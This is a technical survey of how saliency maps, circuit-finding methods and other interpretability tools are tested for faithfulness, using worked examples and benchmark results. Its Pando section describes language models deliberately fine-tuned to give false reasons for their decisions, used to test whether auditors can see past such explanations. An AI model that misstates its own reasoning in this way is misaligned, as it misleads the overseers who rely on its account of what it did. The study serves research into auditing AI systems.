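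3. Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. A heatmap can therefore be faithful, and removing the highlighted parts is a way to test it.

Earlier examples violate all three. Two networks can compute the same function in different ways, the two-pixel network's gradient changes abruptly between nearly identical images, and the inputs of min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂) do not contribute independently at (1, 1).

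A method can be stable without being faithful, although the second assumption may suggest otherwise. A method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable but reveal nothing about the network.

Accurate localization doesn't make a heatmap faithful either. *RISE* (2018), a paper on a model-agnostic heatmap method, argues that boxes drawn by people can't show whether a heatmap marks the true cause of a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness tests shouldn't involve any human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation was right would already understand the model. They also object to judging explanations against correct answers, since an explanation has to account for the model's mistakes too.

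A measured benefit to users does not show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the explanations that highlight content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights were chosen at random.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed that a map can match human judgement and still be wrong about the network. They applied guided backpropagation, a modified gradient method described below, to a classifier's output for a photograph of a junco, a small bird. The map showed the bird clearly. When they replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, the map hardly changed. A network with random weights has learned nothing about juncos, so the map could not be showing what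 the trained network had learned about them.

Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful, because every explanation simplifies and someone can always find a case where the simplification fails. They propose measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs.

### Deletion and insertion

The most common measures remove the inputs that a map ranks highest and record how the output changes. *RISE* introduced two versions for images. Deletion removes pixels from the highest-ranked down and plots the probability of the class after each step. If the map is good, the probability should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion starts from an empty image and adds pixels in the same order. The probability should then rise quickly, so a larger area is better.

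The two-pixel network needs only four runs to compute both, with black (zero) as the replacement value.

| Pixels present | Input | Cat probability |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (2, 1) | 0.88 |
| Second only | (0, 1) | 0.002 |
| First only | (2, 0) | 0.998 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0.02 |

If a map ranks the first pixel higher, deletion removes that pixel first, and the probability goes from 0.88 to 0.002 to 0.02. The area under straight lines joining these points, on a horizontal axis from 0 to 1, is 0.23. The opposite ranking gives 0.88, 0.998 and 0.02, with an area of 0.72. Ranking the first pixel higher therefore scores better on deletion. It also scores better on insertion, with an area of 0.72 compared with 0.23 for the opposite ranking.

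The score depends only on how the pixels are ranked. The saliency map (3, 1), integrated gradients (4.67, 0.33) and the logit-difference gradient (4, 0) all rank the first pixel above the second, so they get the same score, even though only the logit-difference gradient gives the second pixel zero.

Deletion also tests the effect of large changes. Changing the second pixel slightly doesn't affect the cat probability, but removing the pixel raises it from 0.88 to 0.998, because *h*₂ switches off and *h*₃ switches on.

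The replacement value also matters. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) reports that deletion usually replaces pixels with black, while insertion usually uses a blurred copy of the image. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because its early steps stay close to the original image, whereas insertion from a black image starts far from it. It also found that sharper maps do better on deletion and more spread-out maps on insertion, so the two measures can rank the same methods differently.

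For text, the usual measures are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is how much the output changes when the top-ranked words are removed, and sufficiency is how close the output stays to the original when only those words remain. In an example from *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), a model scores "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive with a probability of 0.78. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives 0.72, so these two words are nearly sufficient.

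All these measures follow one class or answer at a time. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that these measures test answers to "Why husky?" but neglect "Why husky and not shih-tzu?". They propose four new measures for such comparisons.

### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

The main objection to removal tests is that a photograph full of black or grey holes is unlike anything in the training data. If the score falls, the map may have marked the pixels the network relied on, or the holes themselves may have lowered the score.

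Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the size of this problem. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But when they trained a new network on images altered in the same way, it reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed to classify the images was still there, so the first network did badly mainly because the altered images looked unfamiliar to it.

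Their solution, called remove-and-retrain or ROAR, builds this step into the test:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A lower accuracy counts in the map's favour.

They first tried this with the worst possible ranking on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, so the ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until the test had removed all 12 uninformative features and started removing the informative ones.

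On three large image datasets, plain gradients, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and ordinary SmoothGrad all did worse than a random ranking of the pixels. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

The test measures the accuracy of a retrained network, so these results don't show that gradients describe the original network worse than random numbers do. If the original network relied on income, for example, a retrained one could switch to the debt-to-income ratio when income is missing. Accuracy would then stay the same, and an explanation that faithfully highlighted income would score badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend repeating the test with different shares of the features removed, since accuracy should drop sharply once the last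 redundant copy is gone.

The test also gives some maps better scores because of their shape. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing pixels from a dataset of bird photographs without using the network. The table gives accuracy after retraining.

| Share of pixels removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered random pixels | 76% | 73% | 71% | 68% | 62% |
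| One random rectangle | 66% | 44% | 28% | 17% | 5% |

Neighbouring pixels are similar, so a network can compensate for scattered missing pixels but not for one large missing region. Remove-and-retrain therefore gives the random rectangle an excellent score as an explanation.

Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. It still improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons, though many of the differences were small. On ROAD, a variant designed to reduce this kind of distortion, blurring improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons. Across methods, the smoothness of the unblurred maps accounted for 82–95% of the variation in accuracy.

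This casts doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. Some of their advantage may therefore come from the shape of the removed regions. Song and colleagues recommend reporting a map's smoothness alongside its score.

### Repairs for language models

Basu and Chakraborty's ICE keeps the original network but changes what replaces the removed words. Besides deleting words, it fills the gaps with words from other examples in the same dataset, leaving out any that would give away the answer. It also compares each explanation with 50 random word sets of the same size. The "win rate" is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so an uninformative explanation should score about 50%.

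In the film-review example, an empty input gives a probability of 0.50. Keeping "gorgeous" and "seductive" and deleting the rest preserves (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 79%, of the evidence, with a win rate of 92%. Replacing the rest with other words lowers the probability to 0.61, which preserves only 39%, with a win rate of 68%. The two words therefore look strongly faithful when the test deletes the rest of the review, but only moderately faithful when it replaces the rest.

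Basu and Chakraborty tested attention weights and gradients as explanations for seven language models on four English tasks. On the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, attention in a Llama 3.2 model had a win rate of 86% when words were deleted and 43% when they were replaced. On long film reviews, however, replacement usually gave the higher win rate. Neither version is clearly correct, because deletion leaves unnatural fragments and replacement words can introduce misleading evidence.

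With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method had win rates below 50%, and 14 of those used gradients. Basu and Chakraborty call these worse than random, although several were so close to 50% that "no better than random" would be more accurate. In the three models they checked, they found no detectable correlation between an explanation's win rate and its overlap with the words people marked as important.

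F-Fidelity, a 2025 method that Basu and Chakraborty discuss, instead fine-tunes the model until it can handle altered inputs. They point out that the test then applies to the fine-tuned model rather than the one in use.

Huang and Chan make the expected number of words kept the same for every map because older tests, which keep each word with a probability equal to its score, favor maps with higher scores. Suppose one map gives four words scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, and another gives their square roots, about 0.89, 0.63, 0.45 and 0.45. Both maps rank the words the same way, but the first keeps 1.6 words on average and the second keeps 2.4, so the second tends to preserve the output better just by keeping more text. Huang and Chan raise each map's scores to whatever power makes the average number of words kept equal across maps. Here, squaring the second map's scores makes it identical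 to the first.

### The same output by a different route

A model can produce the right output for the wrong reason even when the input is realistic. Zhang and McMillan (2025) showed this in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*. They searched directly for the map with the best insertion score, then tested whether partly filled-in images got their high scores through the same features as the original photograph.

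For each photograph, they switched off the feature maps in the network's last block that mattered most to the prediction, one at a time, until its probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those maps off. If the score depended on the same features as the original prediction, it should fall substantially. The table gives results for 3,000 ImageNet photographs.

| Map | Insertion score, VGG-16 | Share that survived | Insertion score, ResNet-50 | Share that survived |
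|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.45 | 39% | 0.56 | 43% |
| *RISE* | 0.43 | 36% | 0.48 | 38% |
| Direct search | 0.73 | 79% | 0.85 | 82% |
| Direct search with ClipGrad | 0.51 | 36% | 0.59 | 42% |

The maps from the direct search had by far the best insertion scores, but about 80% of each score remained after the features behind the original prediction were switched off, so the network was using other features to reach the same answer. Switching off the same number of random feature maps had almost no effect for any method. The search could also make convolutional networks predict a requested class from an entirely black image in at least 93% of cases, so the evidence came from the mask's pattern alone.

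ClipGrad, Zhang and McMillan's fix, blocks any search step that would push a hidden activation further from its value for the original photograph. This brought the surviving share back to the level of ordinary methods, and the insertion score was still better than theirs.

The ordinary methods showed no comparable sign of rerouting, so the experiment is mainly a reason not to optimise a map for its insertion score. On ImageNet, the direct search also did worse on deletion than every other method, which would also have been grounds for suspicion. Møller and colleagues train a second network to produce maps by optimising the insertion and deletion areas, but Zhang and McMillan did not test that approach. Their check is limited because it depends on switching feature maps off completely, which can create unnatural activations. On a vision transformer, a similar check also did not separate the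 direct search from two established methods.

### Randomizing the weights or the labels

Adebayo and colleagues changed the network instead of the images. In their first test, they replace the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working back towards the input, and compare the map after each stage with the original. In the second, they shuffle the labels of the training images and train a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. This network does no better than chance on new images. If a method gives nearly the same maps for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the maps can't depend on the real relationship between images and labels.

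Guided backpropagation failed these tests. It follows the ordinary backward pass, except that each ReLU also sets any negative gradient to zero.

In the two-pixel network, the cat logit's rates of change with respect to the three hidden units are 2, −1 and 3. The third unit is off, and guided backpropagation also discards the −1, so only *h*₁ passes a signal back. The table shows the effect of replacing the last layer's weights with arbitrary ones.

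| Last layer's weights for "cat" | Plain gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| 2, −1, 3 (original) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| 1, −3, 2 (replacement) | (4, −2) | (1, 1) |

The plain gradient changes, and its sign flips for the second pixel. The guided maps are identical once each is rescaled to a maximum of 1. Other weights could change the guided map even in this example, but large networks have so many units that such differences may largely average out. Adebayo and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image, which would explain why its maps look so good and depend so little on what the network learned.

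Plain gradients passed because they depend on the signs and sizes of the weights in every layer. Grad-CAM passed too, because randomizing the later layers changes the weights it gives to the feature maps.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Both multiply a gradient by the input (or by its difference from a baseline), so the outline of the object stays visible even when the gradient is random. The maps from before and after randomization were still correlated when researchers ignored the signs of the scores, but with the signs included, the correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

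NIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, published its referees' comments under the title *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). One referee doubted the reasoning behind the label test, because the features that help a network classify an image may also help it memorise the image. Another suspected an error because the maps for Guided Grad-CAM, which also failed, looked identical to those for guided backpropagation. The two should have differed wherever Grad-CAM's score was zero.

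### Objections to the randomization tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result depends on the task. In the usual dataset of handwritten digits, the digit is the only thing in the image, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight it. A map for a random network may well highlight it too, so the two maps can be similar even if the method is sensitive to the network.

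They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained the network to name only the one from a particular group of classes. Guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one. It passed on these tasks, as did the plain gradient.

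Guided backpropagation's passes on these tasks show that its output sometimes depends on the network. But the evidence consists of example images, and the method still fails on ordinary photographs, where people would normally use it. Yona and Greenfeld suspect that the test is too weak to distinguish between methods, because so many can pass it on a suitable task.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the test to rank methods. They first criticize structural similarity, a common measure of how alike two maps are. It depends partly on whether the maps vary together from pixel to pixel, so two maps of unrelated random noise score close to zero. A low score counts as good in this test, so noise does extremely well, which may explain some of the success of plain gradients, since they are noisy. In the original experiments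 on an ImageNet classifier, Grad-CAM's smooth maps scored close to those of guided backpropagation on the same measure, even though Adebayo and colleagues judged that Grad-CAM had passed.

Binder and colleagues' second objection is to randomizing from the top layer down, because the lower layers keep their trained weights and strongly active features there stay strongly active. Suppose a layer has two equally large groups of active units, one ten times as strong as the other. If the next layer's weights are random, their formula gives about a 3% chance that the weaker group contributes more than the stronger group to a unit that the stronger group is helping to activate. A faithful map should therefore keep some of its original pattern. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of a ResNet-34,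 the 1,000 class logits remained strongly correlated with their original values, so a faithful explanation should not have changed completely.

Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients when they replaced the top-ranked patches of an image with blurred ones. The randomization test gave the opposite result. The patch test isn't conclusive, because replacing whole patches may favour smooth maps, as remove-and-retrain does. Binder and colleagues recommend using randomization only to check whether a map responds to the weights at all, and not to rank the methods that pass.

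Passing shows only that the map changes when the weights or labels do, and the change may still have little to do with how the network reaches its output. Grad-CAM passes, yet in an experiment by Taimeskhanov and colleagues it highlighted a strip of the image that had no effect on the output. They could identify this error only because they had disconnected part of the network themselves and knew which pixels could not matter. Passing also doesn't protect against people who deliberately manipulate a network's explanations.

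## Tests on networks whose mechanism is known

Taimeskhanov and colleagues disconnected part of a network. Researchers can also build more of a known mechanism into a network, then check an explanation directly against that mechanism. The table lists four ways to do this. A circuit here means the set of components, and the connections between them, that carries out a task.

| Construction | What the researcher knows | What remains unknown |
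|---|---|---|
| Plant a feature in the training data | Which input feature the network must use | How the network computes with it |
| Compile a program into the weights | Every step, and where each variable is stored | Whether trained networks work in a similar way |
| Train a network to follow a given circuit | Which components affect the output on the task's inputs | What happens under other inputs and interventions |
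| Fine-tune a language model on a rule | Which input features decide the output | Where and how the network applies the rule |

### Planting a feature in the data

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work on image classifiers that made the background of a photograph correlate with its label. A network trained on such photographs can use the background or ignore it and recognise the object, so the right heatmap is still uncertain.

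Reassigning the labels at random removes this uncertainty. Suppose a researcher labels each photograph A or B by tossing a coin, then adds a watermark to every photograph labelled A. Nothing else in the pictures predicts the label, so a network that ignores the watermark is right half the time on new photographs prepared the same way.

The network's accuracy then gives a minimum for how often it uses the watermark. The network can be right about both the marked and unmarked versions of a photograph only if the watermark changes its answer; otherwise it is right about exactly one. An accuracy of 95% therefore requires the watermark to change the answer for at least 90% of photographs, since 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95. A faithful heatmap of a marked photograph should usually highlight the watermark, but it is less clear what a heatmap should show for an unmarked one, where the evidence is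 the watermark's absence.

Researchers used modified datasets of this kind to test saliency maps, attention weights and rationales (extracts of the input offered as the reason for a prediction), and reported several deficiencies. They recommended testing new attribution methods this way before relying on them.

The accuracy argument does not show whether the network detects the watermark by its colour, its edges, a single letter or something else. *AttributionLab* (2023) instead tests attribution methods in a fully synthetic setting, which gives more control. The paper acknowledges that such settings may look primitive compared with real datasets and the networks trained on them.

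### Compiling a program into a transformer

Tracr is a compiler that turns a short, readable program into transformer weights without training. The programs are written in RASP, a language designed to match what a transformer can do. Tracr compiles operations on a single position into feed-forward layers, and operations that gather information from several positions into attention heads.

One of Lindner and colleagues' example programs computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "x a c x", the program first marks each "x", giving 1, 0, 0, 1. It then averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. In the compiled transformer, the hidden state at each position has 14 numbers. Twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. Each variable keeps its own place throughout the network, so a researcher can check whether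 a probe finds it in the right layer.

Compiled networks differ from trained ones, however. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero and that it has no superposition. A method could do well on compiled networks by exploiting these properties.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by compressing the hidden state into fewer numbers. They trained one table of weights to do the compression and kept the rest of the network fixed. The training penalised differences from the original network in both the final output and the output of each layer. For the "x"-counting program, 6 numbers worked essentially as well as the original 14.

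Compression worked less well on a program that sorts numbers. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but the average similarity between its layers' outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The original network stored the position each number should move to as a row of zeros with a single one, such as (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) for the third of five places. The compressed network appeared to store it as one quantity that grew with the position. A linear probe with a single threshold could detect "third place" in the original network but not in the compressed one, because there the value for third place lies between those for second and fourth.

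The program therefore no longer described the network exactly, even though training had changed only how the hidden state was packed and had penalised departures from the original. High accuracy on a task does not establish that a trained network follows the intended steps.

### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta and colleagues train all the weights but use extra penalties to keep the mechanism in place. Suppose the intended program computes 3*x* + 2, and unit *a* in the network should hold 3*x*. They run the program on *x* = 1 but replace its value of 3*x* with the value from a run on *x* = 4, so it outputs 12 + 2 = 14. They then run the network on *x* = 1, replace the value of *a* with its value from the network's run on *x* = 4, and penalise any output other than 14.

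This test is not strict enough. Consider a network with *a* = 3*x*, *b* = *x* and *c* = 2 − *x*, whose output is the sum of the three. When *x* is 1 and *a* takes its value from *x* = 4, the network outputs 12 + 1 + 1 = 14, so it passes. But *b* and *c* also affect the output, although the program does not use them. If only *b* takes its value from *x* = 4, the output changes from 5 to 8.

Gupta and colleagues therefore also replace the activations of components outside the circuit and penalise any change in the output. They trained the main models until each passed both kinds of test on every validation example. Their collection, InterpBench, contains 86 small transformers. Of these, 85 are based on Tracr programs, and the other performs a simplified version of the name-completion task about Mary and John. In the example they show, the weights are distributed much more like those of an ordinary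 trained network than those of a compiled one.

The penalties apply only to activations that occur on the task's own inputs. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead, some components outside the circuits affected the output. They acknowledge that the built-in circuits may not be entirely accurate, but add that many researchers already consider zeroing activations unreliable.

They compared five methods for finding circuits on 16 of the models. Each method's score was the chance that it ranked a connection in the circuit above one outside it. ACDC, which tests connections by removing them and keeps those whose removal matters, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which trains a mask over the components (*p* ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons, which relied mostly on circuits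 that people had worked out by hand, had not shown which of the two was better.

Attribution patching did poorly when applied to connections. A version that averages gradients along a path, as integrated gradients does, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. The averaging evidently helped, but sixteen models are too few to show that this version and ACDC are equally good.

The poor result for plain attribution patching may be partly due to how the models were trained. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models until the models passed every test. Small gradients would most affect a method that relies on gradients at a single point.

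### One known circuit among learned ones

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested circuit-finding methods on five models in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. They built a known circuit into one model, following InterpBench. The other four are ordinary language models with no known circuit to check the methods' answers against.

For the ordinary models, they keep only the connections that a method ranks highest and replace the rest with activations from a contrasting input. They then calculate how much of the model's behaviour remains:

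*f* = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing))

where *m* is the difference between two answers' logits and "nothing" means that every connection has been replaced. If the whole model gives a difference of 3, nothing gives −2 and the circuit gives 2, then *f* is 4/5, or 0.8. The final score averages the distance between *f* and 1 over circuits of many sizes, so 0 is perfect.

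The table gives results for the task of choosing the right name. Higher is better in the first column of numbers, where 0.5 is chance, and lower is better in the other two.

| Method | Known circuit | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Activation patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, gradients averaged over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
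| Attribution patching, gradients averaged over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Activation patching, which attribution patching only approximates, did worse than chance on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Activation patching is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and it tests connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. A result from one small model does not show that activation patching is generally poor, and it was the best method on GPT-2 small. But relevance patching beat attribution patching on how well it agreed with activation patching, and this result shows that such agreement does not mean a method has found the right circuit.

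The ranking of methods also changes from column to column. Information flow routes, which looks for similar vectors in connected components and uses no interventions, tied with one gradient method at 0.71 on the known circuit. On GPT-2 small, it scored 0.42 and the gradient method scored 0.03. A good score on a built-in circuit is therefore weak evidence that a method will pass intervention tests on a model that learned its own circuit.

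MIB also tests methods that look for a particular variable inside a model. One hypothesis is that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one. To test it, researchers run the model on 17 + 25 but replace its supposed carry variable with the value from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should change from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search, which trains a direction for such swaps, got the predicted answer 54% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, and 65% in the best layer.

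These percentages are difficult to interpret because nobody knows whether Llama adds by carrying. The method may have missed the carry variable, or the variable may not exist. Testing the method on a network with a built-in carry would distinguish between these two cases.

Across MIB's tasks, features from sparse autoencoders were no better than plain neurons for finding such variables. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that nonlinear methods found variables substantially better in a later competition on the same benchmark. But more flexible methods also have more ways to produce the predicted answer artificially, as distributed alignment search often did in Liu and Chen's models with hidden pathways.

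### Internal evidence or better questioning

Companies may want to look inside a language model because its own account of its behaviour could be wrong. But an auditor who uses a tool to look inside the model and then predicts its behaviour correctly may not have needed the tool. The auditor could have worked out the rule from examples or by asking the model. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this problem the elicitation confounder, where elicitation means drawing out information by questioning.

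They prove a limit on how much an internal tool can help. Suppose an auditor already has some examples *D* and the model's explanation *V*, and wants to predict its output *Y* on a new input *X*. Adding the tool's output *W* can raise the best possible accuracy by at most

√(*I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)/2)

where *I* is the information that *W* adds about *Y* beyond everything else the auditor has. It is measured in nats, units of about 1.44 bits. If the tool adds 0.02 nats, accuracy can rise by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If the model has already explained its rule completely, the tool adds nothing. A fair test must therefore control what the model reveals when asked.

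### Pando's planted rules

Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, to make yes-or-no decisions. Each model learned its own rule for one of three scenarios: buying a car, choosing a film, or judging whether a request violates a policy. Every input has ten named fields, five with two possible values and five numeric. For a car, the fields include brand, colour, condition, horsepower and price.

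The rules are decision trees that use one to four of the fields. A one-field rule might be "yes if the car is used". Larger trees can have a different threshold on each branch, so a four-field tree has 15 decision points. Zhong and colleagues trained each model on 100,000 examples in about 1,000 wordings, and kept it only if it was more than 95% accurate in a wording it had not seen.

A third of the models learned only the decisions. Another third also learned to give the true reason for each decision. The remaining third learned to give false reasons, taken from another tree that shared no fields with the real one. For example, a model that decided by the car's condition might give the price as its reason.

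The test for each model had four steps:

1. Choose ten inputs at random and record the model's decisions.
2. Compute one tool's output for those ten inputs.
3. Give the decisions and the tool's output to GPT-5.1, and ask it to write down the rule.
4. Have GPT-4.1 apply that rule to 90 other inputs, and count how often its answers match the model's.

Zhong and colleagues varied only the tool's output. Their gradient method takes the gradient of the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit and adds up its size at each token in a field. Using the difference avoids Srinivas and Fleuret's logit-shift objection. Relevance patching (RelP) scores fields the same way but uses LRP's rules in the backward pass. The logit lens converts the hidden state after each layer into logits for the next token, as though that layer were the last. Circuit tracing produces a graph of internal features connected by attributions.

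Three comparisons needed no access to the model's internals. One gave GPT-5.1 only the ten examples. Another asked the model for its reason by starting its reply with its own decision and "because", then letting it continue. The third, tree voting, sampled 200,000 decision trees, kept those that fitted the ten examples and took a majority vote, without using a language model.

### What improved the predictions

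The first three columns of numbers give accuracy on the 90 new inputs. The last gives the F1 score for naming the right fields, for models with no explanation training. F1 combines the proportion of named fields that are in the rule with the proportion of the rule's fields that were named. GPT-5.1 named the fields, except for tree voting, where the fields its trees used most count as named. All numbers are percentages.

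| Information used | No explanations | True explanations | False explanations | Fields, no explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| Examples and the model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Examples and gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 73.6 |
| Examples and RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Examples and sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 | 63.2 |
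| Examples and the logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 | 62.1 |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 | 60.2 |
| Tree voting on the examples | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 68.0 |

Asking the models to explain themselves gave the best predictions when their explanations were truthful. When they gave false reasons, asking gave slightly worse predictions than ignoring them, and GPT-5.1 wrongly named fields from the false rule more often than expected by chance.

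Gradients and RelP beat the examples alone in all three conditions, while the other internal methods mostly made little difference. The advantage was modest, but the same pattern appeared in all three scenarios. Without explanations, RelP added 4.7 percentage points on average and plain gradients added 2.9, each with a 90% confidence interval of about ±2 points.

Tree voting uses the fact that the rule is a decision tree, which GPT-5.1 isn't given, but it doesn't use the model's internals. It predicted about as well as plain gradients did, and with false explanations it nearly matched RelP. An auditor who correctly guesses the general form of a rule can therefore gain about as much accuracy from ten examples as another auditor gains from gradients.

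The scores for naming fields are better evidence that gradients add something. RelP scores 16.8 points higher on this measure than the examples alone and 10.4 points higher than tree voting. Much of this advantage disappears from the accuracy scores because predicting a decision also requires the thresholds. With four-field rules, RelP raised the field score from 34.0% to 56.7% but accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%, since ten examples give little information about 15 thresholds, even to someone who knows which fields matter.

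RelP's lead in accuracy also depended on the number of examples. When explanations were absent or false, the lead was about ten points with only three examples, and it shrank as the number grew. Pando thus measures how much gradients help an auditor who can see only a few of a model's decisions.

An auditor who could choose the inputs could also test each field without internal access to the model. Zhong and colleagues did this to confirm which fields each model used. They gave each field 10,000 random values while holding the others fixed, and counted the field as relevant if the output changed more than 1% of the time. But the benchmark's rules forbid altering the ten inputs, and the same restriction applied to an AI agent that was searching for better methods.

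### What the internal scores respond to

Zhong and colleagues also examined the scores without using a language model to interpret them. For the five two-valued fields in 80 of the car-buying models, they asked how much of the variation in a method's scores came from which field it was, how much from the field's value, and how much from whether the field was in the model's rule.

Suppose a method scores brand at 10 and colour at 2 in every model, whatever the rule. All the variation in the scores comes from the field, so they can't help anyone find the rule. If the method instead scores any field at 8 when it is in the rule and 2 when it isn't, the variation comes from whether the field is in the rule. The table gives the proportion of variation explained by the field alone, then the extra proportion explained by adding the other two.

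| Scores | Which field | Its value | Whether it is in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.555 |
| Gradients | 0.053 | 0.020 | 0.190 |
| Logit lens | 0.468 | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| Autoencoder features, chosen for distinctive activity | 0.329 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Autoencoder features, chosen by gradient | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

RelP and gradients mainly respond to the rule. The logit lens and features chosen for distinctive activity mainly respond to which field is present, much as a probe can detect a property that the network never uses. Features chosen by gradient respond to none of the three.

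A related test covered all ten fields, including the numeric ones. It measured how often a field scored higher in a model whose rule uses it than in one whose rule doesn't. The averages were 0.90 for RelP, 0.85 for gradients, and about 0.50, which is chance level, for the logit lens and the autoencoder features.

Gradients are informative in Pando, which is slightly surprising because an exact decision tree is flat except at its thresholds, so almost all of its gradients are zero. They presumably work because the fine-tuned network only approximates the tree, and its logits keep changing smoothly away from the thresholds. A network that followed its rule more sharply could give weaker gradients, as saturated networks do.

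The poor result for sparse autoencoders may partly reflect how they were tested. Zhong and colleagues scored a field by adding up the features whose automatically written descriptions mentioned it. Features chosen by gradient had descriptions such as "scientific terminology and references", which almost never mentioned cars. The features could still carry information about the rule that their descriptions miss. The autoencoders also came from the original Gemma model, before it learned any rule. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning, which might have kept the model closer to the original, did not help.

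### Limits of the Pando results

Pando uses one small model and simple rules. The input names every field that could matter, so a gradient method only has to add up scores over the words for "colour" or "price". A concept such as an applicant's apparent honesty would be harder to score because no particular words stand for it.

The accuracy results also depend on how well GPT-5.1 reads each tool's output. For gradients and RelP, GPT-5.1 was told that fields with higher scores were more likely to be in the rule. A circuit-tracing graph could be about 200,000 tokens long even after filtering, so a stronger model might get more from it. The analysis of variation, which doesn't depend on GPT-5.1, supports the gradient methods, but it didn't include circuit tracing.

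An AI agent, Claude Code, spent about 25 hours trying to improve on these results and tested 78 variants. Its best version combined RelP with the model's stated reasons, candidate rules and better instructions, but used no new kind of internal evidence. It reached 82.7% on the car-buying models, compared with 80.7% for RelP, and 80.6% on the other two scenarios, compared with 79.2% for RelP. These gains are mostly within the margin of error.

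None of the methods in the main comparison was a trained probe. The agent tried probes only briefly, while searching for higher scores, and discarded them. An ordinary probe isn't suited to the task. It predicts something that varies between inputs, such as a car's colour. The colour is probably readable in every model, whether or not the rule uses it, because the input states it. A probe trained on one model can't learn whether that model's rule uses colour, because the answer is the same for every input. A fairer trial would combine a colour probe's direction with a gradient, as TCAV does.

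The correct answer in Pando also describes the model's behaviour, and Zhong and colleagues do not claim that the models store their rules as trees. The results show which methods help identify the inputs that matter, but they can't confirm a claim about which attention heads or neurons apply the rule.

### From planted mechanisms to learned ones

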